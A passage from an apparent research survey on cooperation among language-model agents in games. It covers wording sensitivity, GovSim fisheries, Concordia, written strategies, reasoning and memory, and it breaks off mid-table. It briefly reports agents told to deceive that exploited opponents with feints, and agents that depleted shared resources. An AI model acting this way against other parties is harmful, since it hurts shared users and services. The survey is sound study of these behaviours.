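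Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. When they rewrote the personas from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of decisions, but the share of reposts and replies directed at agents with a different opinion rose by about five percentage points. Although the simulation contained no social dilemma, the result suggests that formatting can affect whom agents interact with, and so might also affect partner selection.

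### Recognising the game

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tried to separate recognition of the game from the effect of particular words. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds and answered with only the name of an action. The researchers removed cues step by step. They dropped the name of the game, then doubled every payoff and added one (which leaves the incentives unchanged), and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". These are the cooperation rates:

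| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, by name | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed task, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating when the prompt omitted the game's name, and stopped cooperating reliably only when it omitted the word "Cooperate". Llama-3-8B defected when the prompt named the game and often cooperated when it did not. Recognizing the game can therefore lower cooperation as well as raise it, so experimenters cannot correct for recognition by assuming that measured rates are always too high.

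The models played poorly even with neutral labels. On 48 randomly generated games with the same two labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of cases and Llama-3-70B in none. These models date from 2024, and their automatic cooperation depended on answering immediately, without reasoning first. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before each move in the named game, it defected almost every time. The results are strong evidence that action labels can produce cooperation, but they don't show well how much labels do so in current models.

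The problem also affects simulations of social behaviour that are not games. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier simulations under stricter rules, including that agents should not be able to tell what the experiment was about. The effects first reported, such as herding and converging beliefs, often disappeared or reversed.

### Human-like totals from agents unlike people

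Some researchers treat a match with human data as a sign that agents cooperate for reasons similar to people's. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this with populations of per-round agents on the networks used in an earlier human experiment. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours. The researchers called the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

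For each neighbour, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, since defecting earns more against a cooperator but makes no difference against a defector.

Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers chose the one closest to the human results on the lattice, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. Like people, its agents cooperated less over the early rounds and then settled at a steady level. The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

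| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, reshuffled every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages match only roughly, and the best of nine candidates was likely to show some resemblance anyway. The match is weaker for individuals, because people varied widely in how often they cooperated, while agents on the lattice were nearly alike.

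The agents also followed different rules from people. A person's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on that person's own last move. On the fixed lattice, when agents had just cooperated, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. When they had just defected, their chance of cooperating moved in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated.

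Because some human participants may have played without a stable strategy, the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random. On the fixed lattice, this reduced the typical error after cooperation from 40 points to 26 and brought the round-to-round fluctuations closer to the human ones. Some of this improvement was automatic, because random players cooperate half the time. Even if the other agents had not changed, average cooperation would have risen from 29% to about 33% and the spread between individuals from 7 points to at least 10.

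A simple benchmark shows that the mixture explains little of the variation between individuals. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated players who ignored everyone else and cooperated with a fixed probability equal to the human average. On the fixed lattice, these players reproduced the distribution of individual cooperation rates almost as well as the mixture did. On the fixed uneven network, they did better than either the mixture or the Llama agents alone. The mixture did clearly better than these players only on the reshuffled networks.

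The agents' cooperation may still be real, but for these reasons experiments with people are an unreliable guide to how language-model agents will respond to a defecting neighbour. Much of the support for partner selection comes from such experiments.

### Changing the size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves each player's best choice unchanged. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *More at Stake*, used this fact to test whether models respond to incentives or to numerals. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with penalties as payoffs, choosing between "Option A" and "Option B". The researchers multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish persona.

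The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate over the ten factors. The last two columns give the effect of the persona in percentage points, with a positive number where the cooperative persona produced more cooperation than the selfish one:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, factor 0.1 or less | Persona effect, factor 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
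| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Averaged over the five models, cooperation rose with the payoffs, mainly because of Grok and GPT. Qwen cooperated slightly less as payoffs grew, and Claude's rate dipped and then recovered. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where penalties were fractions. Raising penalties from ordinary to very large amounts had no consistent effect. The study therefore does not show that higher stakes make agents more cooperative. Unfamiliar decimals could explain the pattern just as well as small stakes.

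The persona results are stranger, because with the smallest penalties all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona. Huynh and colleagues do not claim to know why, but the models may have mistaken the penalties for rewards. Before scaling, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 10. If these losses were rewards, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma with the options swapped, and option B, which the study counts as cooperation, would earn a player more whatever the other player did. A selfish agent would then choose B and a cooperative one A, as Qwen and Grok mostly did.

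The Arabic and Chinese prompts made it easy to mistake penalties for rewards, because they listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward. If this misreading is the explanation, some of the agents recorded as cooperating were trying to defect. The very small difference between the two games also shows why a neutral label does not guarantee that an agent has understood the choice.

### Whether a number in a prompt is a stake

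A more radical objection would apply even if every rewording of the prompt gave the same result. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Downes, Milletich and Hirst argue that cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict. Language models learn to predict text about such parties, but they neither gain nor lose from the outcomes they describe. An agent that reads "you receive 5 points" learns a fact about a story. On this account, its choice is a guess about how the story continues, and better prompts will not turn it into a decision about its own interests.

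Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B had an internal push towards the cooperative answer before the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant, and that the push was weaker afterwards. This result, which covers only one model and one game, has been cited as evidence that the habit of cooperating comes from text.

Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot with 540 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew on a shared store for eight periods. In one condition, what an agent took had no later consequences. In another, the units an agent took went into a reserve that lost 20 units each period, and the software removed any agent whose reserve ran out. An agent needed to take an average of 13.75 units a period to avoid removal.

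Llama and Nova agents planned around the group's supply when they had no reserves, but when they had reserves, they planned to take about what they needed to survive. Claude agents' plans did not change. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves ran out, although they could have taken more without harming anyone. This fits the idea that the agents were acting out a story about restraint and neglecting the rules.

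But the pilot could not test cooperation. The software granted every request in full, and what one agent took could not affect another's survival, so Downes and colleagues acknowledge that there was no dilemma. The agents with reserves also had extra arithmetic to do, which could have changed their plans whether or not survival mattered to them. The researchers also accept that a model with fixed weights could in principle pursue an objective described in its prompt.

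The argument that measured cooperation reflects the prompt is less damaging to studies of shared resources than to studies that use agents as stand-ins for people or explain cooperation by an agent's concern for its own future. An assistant that floods a service with requests slows it for everyone, whether or not the assistant has anything to lose, and the users who choose among assistants have real interests.

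### Which claims survive

Deployed agents also act on prompts. An assistant on a shared API gets instructions from a developer and a user, and neither will have checked that a bulleted list has the same effect as a paragraph. Two firms could give one model the same goal in different formats and get opposite behaviour. The 75-point gap therefore shows a deployment risk as well as a measurement flaw. Neither 98% nor 23% can be treated as a fixed property of GPT-5.2, however, and predicting how a real population will behave would require knowing which prompts people use.

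Experimenters can reduce the problem through their choice of words. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude, and Tewolde and colleagues called the actions A0 and A1. In the position paper, Ye and colleagues propose that researchers also publish an audit with each result. Researchers would state the claim, list the features they varied, and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. To limit the work, Ye and colleagues would require more checks for a policy recommendation than for an exploratory finding.

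The objection that measured cooperation reflects the prompt weakens claims about levels of cooperation more than claims about differences under constant wording. The gap that Willis and colleagues found between groups of 4 and 64 is fairly safe from it, because agents in both drew from the same set of finished programs. Another prompt might have produced programs with a smaller gap, but wording cannot explain why the same programs did worse in larger groups. The objection applies even less to the partner-selection result of Anastassacos and colleagues, because their learning agents had no prompts.

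CoopEval compared mechanisms using prompts that were identical except for the text each mechanism added, so the differences in cooperation could come from the mechanisms themselves or from how they were described. Nobody has checked whether the ranking holds when the descriptions change.

The evidence on gossip is more open to the objection that measured cooperation reflects the prompt. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, several models cooperated less when a number replaced each gossip message, even when the prompt explained the number. It is still unknown how much of the gain from gossip came from words of praise and blame rather than from information about a partner's conduct.

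## Does a strategy written once represent an agent that decides every round?

Besides choosing the wording, experimenters choose whether a model plays a game itself, deciding each round, or writes a program that plays it. Nearly all results for hundreds of agents in social dilemmas come from such programs, as does the collapse of cooperation that Willis and colleagues found in groups of 64. Most results for per-round agents come from groups of two to six. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed 625 per-round agents on a lattice, but each played with only four neighbours. If programs and per-round agents behave differently, the results for large groups are poor evidence about assistants that consult a model before every request.

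### Why experimenters use written strategies

The main reason is cost. Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256 agents over 20 rounds. If each agent queried a model for each decision, one game would need

256 × 20 = 5,120 calls

The number of collective agents in a group of 256 can be anything from 0 to 256, which makes 257 mixtures. Playing each one 200 times would need

257 × 200 × 5,120 = 263,168,000 calls

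That figure covers one model in one game. The simulations of imitation would need even more model calls. With 512 users, four games of 20 rounds per generation, 2,000 generations and 100 runs, agents make about 8.2 billion decisions for each game and group size. Writing the 9,216 strategies took 18,432 calls, two for each strategy, plus a few repeats when the code failed. After that, the programs could play any number of games without querying a model.

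The method comes from an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Willis and colleagues give two other reasons for using it. Agents that decide every round can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves, so a low score may mean that the agent misread the history, not that its strategy was poor. Developers can also inspect a program before releasing it.

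### GovSim: sharing a resource and talking about it

The best-known test of per-round agents with a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the software carries out all five decisions at once.
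2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. The agents can catch 50 tons a month between them from a full lake, or 10 each, without reducing the next month's stock. Each agent then gets 120 tons over 12 months. If they divide up the whole lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and the run ends. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12.

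In 2024, most models failed this test, and eight of the 13 in the main results never survived a run. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two mathematically equivalent scenarios, while Claude 3 Opus survived in 46.7%. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

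*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as in the original study, and DeepSeek-V3, which that study had not tested, survived every run. GPT-4o also survived every run but caught only 59% of the sustainable maximum, so agents can survive every time and still lose much of the possible catch by fishing too little.

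The mixed groups in that study come closest to showing the effect of conversation, which a silent program leaves out. Five GPT-4o mini agents each caught 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake before their first conversation. A single GPT-4o mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents also caught 20 tons at first, but agreed to cut its catch to 10 after another agent explained the danger. Groups with that mixture survived all 12 months. The GPT-4o mini agent also cut its catch when grouped with four GPT-4 Turbo agents, but those groups lasted less than four months on average.

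Curvo and colleagues credit the change to communication. However, the GPT-4o mini agent could also see that the others had caught less, and a program could respond to that without any conversation. The experiment did not include the same mixed groups without discussion, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

Newer versions of GovSim let agents change the rules as they play. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents could pass laws that fined members for large catches, moved resources between members or expelled someone. Across eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the ability to pass laws raised the share of runs in which all five agents survived from 52.5% to 75.0% when fish were plentiful. The advantage disappeared when there was too little for everyone. In those runs, agents proposed laws that would have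 saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted these laws down. A program written before the game could not draft such a law or argue for it.

### Concordia: an agent among unfamiliar partners

GovSim usually fills a group with copies of one model, whereas Concordia, a natural-language simulator, tests how an agent does with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the entries differed only in the code around it, such as the agent's memory.

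The organisers tested the agents in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In one type of scenario, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but a worker who stays at work earns that day's wage as well. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "game master" decides what happens and calculates the payoffs.

Each agent played in two kinds of group. In resident mode, most of the group were copies of the agent and the rest were characters supplied by the organisers, which tested whether cooperation could withstand outsiders. In visitor mode, those characters were the majority, and the agent had to work out their customs. The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest the scenario allowed and 1 the highest. They then ranked the agents using Elo ratings, a system from chess, and had the leading agents play one another.

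The average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline. Gemma 2 9B dates from 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant replies, so the average is a poor guide to current agents. But the result suggests that tests without conversation leave out abilities that affect whether groups cooperate.

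### Agents that cooperate without adapting

A written strategy would be a good substitute for an agent that decides every round if the agent followed a fixed rule anyway. Huynh and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), using 3,950 collective-risk games with six players and ten rounds. The group's target was 120 units, so an equal share was 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

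The first experiment put six copies of one model in each group and varied the risk of disaster from 0% to 100%. The table gives the average amount that each agent paid, how often groups reached the target, and how much of the best possible expected payoff they lost:

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at 10% and 90% risk | Target reached | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
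| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% | 80% |

The first four models paid almost the same amount whether the risk was above or below 50%, the point at which reaching the target becomes worthwhile for the group. A very cautious player might pay at a risk of 10%, but caution cannot explain paying at zero risk, when there is nothing to prevent.

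The models also lost money in different ways. Grok kept paying after its group had reached the target. Qwen paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the last, so its groups just missed the target. GPT-5.6 Luna groups that were exactly on schedule before the last round succeeded 92% of the time, but those slightly ahead succeeded only 27%, because too many agents left the last payment to others.

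The original prompt did not specify a goal for the agents. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, Claude's payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the level of risk under the new prompt, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Some of the apparent failure to adapt therefore came from the missing goal, but most of the models still largely ignored the size of the risk when given a goal.

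In separate calls, the researchers asked agents whether paying the fair share or paying nothing had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they did not change what they paid.

The next experiment placed one model among five scripted partners, so that the researchers could calculate the best response exactly. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to pay the fair share. Still, for every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while risk explained at most 5%. Claude and Gemini nearly always stopped paying once nothing they did could affect the outcome, but Qwen and Grok kept paying and wasted between 8 and 16 units per game. "Without adaptation" therefore fairly describes how most of the models handled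 risk, but it is too strong for how they treated other players.

One agent's habit of skipping the last payment could make a mixed group miss its target. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because no other agent made up for Qwen's missing payment. Imitation within a single group could favour that habit. At a risk of 90%, the models that imitation favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

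### How much fixed code would lose

Huynh and colleagues also checked how well simple rules could predict 28,400 decisions by each model:

| Model | Always pay 2 | Best simple rule | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 86% (stop once the outcome is settled) | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 99% (pay what the target still requires) | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% | 94% (repeat the last move) | 95% |
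| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 94% (pay 2, then nothing in the last round) | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 41% | 86% (repeat the last move) | 91% |

The decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on the state of the game. Removing the level of risk from its inputs reduced its accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. So for these models in this game, a small program could replace the agent and make nearly all the same moves.

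But a rule can match most of an agent's moves and still produce a different outcome. "Always pay 2" predicts 86% of Qwen's decisions, yet six programs following that rule would reach the target in every game, while six Qwen agents reached it in 2% of games. The rule that skips the last payment is only eight percentage points more accurate, but it correctly predicts failure. Claude's tree mispredicts about eight of the 60 decisions in a game, and when the target is exact, one mistake can change the result.

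Code fitted to an agent's behaviour also differs from code that the agent's model writes. Huynh and colleagues derived their rules from observed moves, whereas Willis and colleagues ask a model to plan. The answers to the payoff questions suggest that these methods could produce different strategies. A model that can identify when paying is not worth the risk might write that calculation into a program, even though it ignores the calculation when it plays round by round. Its program would then respond to risk more than the agent does. The evidence that agents don't adapt therefore supports replacing them with copies of their behaviour much more strongly than it supports replacing them with strategies they write.

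### Letting models revise their code

Some studies fall between the two methods. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each agent then read its opponent's code and the record of play and wrote a new program, for ten versions in all. Each version took two calls, so an agent could play 100 rounds with 20 calls, instead of the 100 needed to decide every round. Agents told to deceive when useful tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints. An agent that writes its strategy only once cannot revise it after reading an opponent's code, though few users will be able to read the code of other people's assistants.

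Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, measured how much revision can improve a program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for ten agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody pays to clean a river. The models revised their code three times, seeing either the average reward alone or the reward along with measures such as equality. These are the total rewards per time step:

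| Model | First version | Revised, reward only | Revised, with social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Gallego explains that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same low reward, but the other measures differ between the two cases, so the model can use them to identify which mistake to fix. In a second game, where agents collected apples without having to clean, the extra measures made little difference.

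The improvement suggests that some of the poor results in Willis and colleagues' study may come from first drafts. However, all ten of Gallego's agents ran the same code, so a change that raised the average reward helped the whole group, and no agent could free-ride on others running a different program. The experiment shows that revision can improve coordination, but not that it makes agents with competing users more cooperative.

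### A direct test

Written strategies leave out conversation, persuasion and any change of plan that the code did not anticipate. Conversation might have prevented the rota failures in Willis and colleagues' February version. Curvo and colleagues' agents discussed rotas when the shared task was taking out household rubbish, and sometimes adopted them. Studies in which agents decide every round can include all these things, but high costs keep groups small and repetitions few, and no one can inspect an agent's strategy in advance.

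Comparing GovSim with Willis and colleagues' common-pool game cannot show which method is more realistic, because the two also differ in their models, prompts, permitted harvests and whether agents can talk. Running GovSim without conversation would remove one of these differences. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that decided every round. The agents harvested a total of 207 when told to predict one another's actions, and 400 when told to work out a division of labour from the shared situation. A per-round test without communication is therefore feasible, but its result can depend heavily on how the agents are told to reason.

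A direct test would have the same model play the same game in groups of the same size, once with written strategies and once with per-round agents. Both would get the same rules, the same attitude word and the same information about earlier rounds. None of these studies included this comparison. It would be practical for small groups. With four players, 20 rounds, five mixtures and 200 games per mixture, the per-round half would need 80,000 calls, fewer than the roughly 187,000 decisions made by the models in Huynh and colleagues' study. The same design would need about 1.1 million calls for groups of 16 and 16.6 million for groups of 64, although fewer repetitions would reduce both figures.

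Researchers could also show a per-round agent the histories that Willis and colleagues use for fingerprints, fill in the program's own earlier moves, and ask for the next move. Asking once per history would take 5,461 calls and show where the agent and the program choose different moves, even if their average cooperation rates match. Placing a single per-round agent in a group of programs, as in Concordia's visitor mode, would show whether the difference affects the other players. Conversation should be tested separately, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether talking or deciding every round had changed the result.

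## Does stronger reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Agents that decide every round also differ in how much they reason before each move. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Asking an ordinary model to work step by step, called chain-of-thought prompting, can have a similar effect. Two studies from 2025 reported that agents that reasoned more were less cooperative. If that holds in general, each improvement in reasoning makes shared resources harder to protect.

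### Switching reasoning on

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o in a one-off public goods game with four players, 100 points each and a multiplier of 2. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. The paper's title comes from an experiment in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who reflected.

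They then compared models with and without reasoning in five families, with 100 trials of each game. These are the cooperation rates:

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |
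| Qwen3-30B / extended thinking | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. Each of the first three pairs consists of two different models, so other differences in training could explain some of the gap. The Claude and Qwen pairs are better comparisons because each is a single model with thinking mode off and on. In the prisoner's dilemma, thinking lowered Claude's cooperation by four percentage points and Qwen's by 100, from full cooperation to none.

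Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 agents into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. Full cooperation would have added 4,000 points to a group's endowments. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o agents contributed less as the game went on, while o1 agents contributed somewhat more than they did in all-o1 groups.

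### Joining a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model a choice that people had faced in an earlier experiment. In each of 15 rounds, each agent joined either an institution with sanctions or one without. It then contributed some of its 20 tokens to that institution's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Names changed every round, so agents could not build individual reputations.

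| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
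| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The researchers sorted the models into four behavioural types:

- Increasingly cooperative: all four models without built-in reasoning moved towards high contributions, mostly within the sanctioning institution.
- Increasingly defecting: o1-mini abandoned sanctions and eventually contributed nothing.
- No change: o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about half its tokens, whatever the results.
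- Unstable: o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and defecting.

The unstable type is the least certain because the budget allowed only one run of each of those two models, compared with five of each of the others.

The o3-mini results also complicate the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation. They are the study's only comparison of reasoning effort levels within one model, and the average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Payoffs fell, probably because each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, contributions of 12.6 tokens would give each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents at high effort ended up with 37, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

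The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results apply to that generation. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* makes a similar argument from a game in which Qwen2.5-7B free-rode and Llama3-8B cooperated, but the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning.

### Longer memory

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that showing agents more past rounds of a repeated game often reduces cooperation, even though a longer record should help by letting them reward or punish more of what their partners have done. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four games with the same basic rules as CoopEval's. Two or three copies of one model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise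 their long-run total payoff and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80.

Cooperation declined as models saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% throughout that range.

The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the latest two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 7% to 97%, and Llama-4-Scout's from 2% to 88%. An early defection soon drops out of a short history but stays visible in a long one, where it can keep prompting retaliation.

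The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for an action without reasoning. The largest difference was in the trust game, where reasoning lowered cooperation from 100% to 6.9% for Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds. The next two largest were in the traveler's dilemma, where reasoning lowered cooperation from 85.2% to 8.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 100% to 35.3% for Gemma-3-12B.

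The Qwen cooperation figure overstates how much reasoning hurt payoffs, because only the highest price, 5, counts as cooperation in this version of the traveler's dilemma. With reasoning, the Qwen agents' average payoff per round fell by about a fifth, from 4.85 to 3.97, so they seem to have settled on a price of 4.

Averaging over the four games hides these drops. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because strong models cooperate fully in the easier games with or without reasoning. There is also a second reason, which is that reasoning sometimes raises cooperation. These are the rates with 80 visible rounds, first without reasoning and then with it:

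| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% | 100% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 98% | 85% → 8% | 100% → 98% | 96% → 76% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 0% → 53% | 100% → 35% | 0% → 10% | 50% → 49% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 100% → 100% | 70% → 46% | 67% → 100% | 10% → 2% | 62% → 62% |

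Gemma's average barely changes because a gain of 53 points in one game offsets most of a loss of 65 in another. An average can therefore hide a large loss, but reporting each model's largest drop, as the researchers do, leaves out the gains. Comparing the declines over all 28 combinations is a fairer test of whether reasoning makes long memory more harmful. With reasoning, average cooperation falls from 77% with two visible rounds to 50% with 80 visible rounds. Without reasoning, it falls from 75% to 60%, so long memory reduces cooperation in both cases, but by nearly twice as much with reasoning.

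### Recent models that defect without reasoning

By 2026, reasoning no longer predicted whether a model would cooperate in one-off games, since CoopEval's newer models nearly always defected with or without it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this could be because developers now train all their models on text from earlier reasoning models. Non-reasoning models would then have learned to defect as reasoning models do.

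The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Only one of CoopEval's six models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, answered without writing out any steps. Qwen3-30B is classed as a non-reasoning model, but CoopEval prompted it to reason step by step. CoopEval also instructed every agent to maximise its own points, which Li and Shirado did not. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only about half of CoopEval's, so the different prompt may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

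In repeated games, however, the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso (2026) reports this in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%.

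Newer models were not consistently less cooperative either. Among Google's models, the cooperation rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

None of these comparisons includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show whether reasoning still affects cooperation in the newest models.

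### Three explanations

Reasoning models might defect because they are better at calculating. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defection is a dominant action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and a model that works through the payoffs is more likely to find this. Training that rewards success at tasks might also make models competitive. Li and Shirado point out that some reasoning techniques come from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Or the models may just be following instructions to maximise their own payoff.

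All three predict defection in a one-off game where the prompt tells agents to maximise their own points. They differ elsewhere:

| Explanation | Repeated game with no known end | Mechanism that makes cooperation pay | Agents told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better calculation | Cooperates with partners that reciprocate | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Competitive habit from training | Often defects, even at a loss | Cooperates less than the payoffs justify | Still defects at times |
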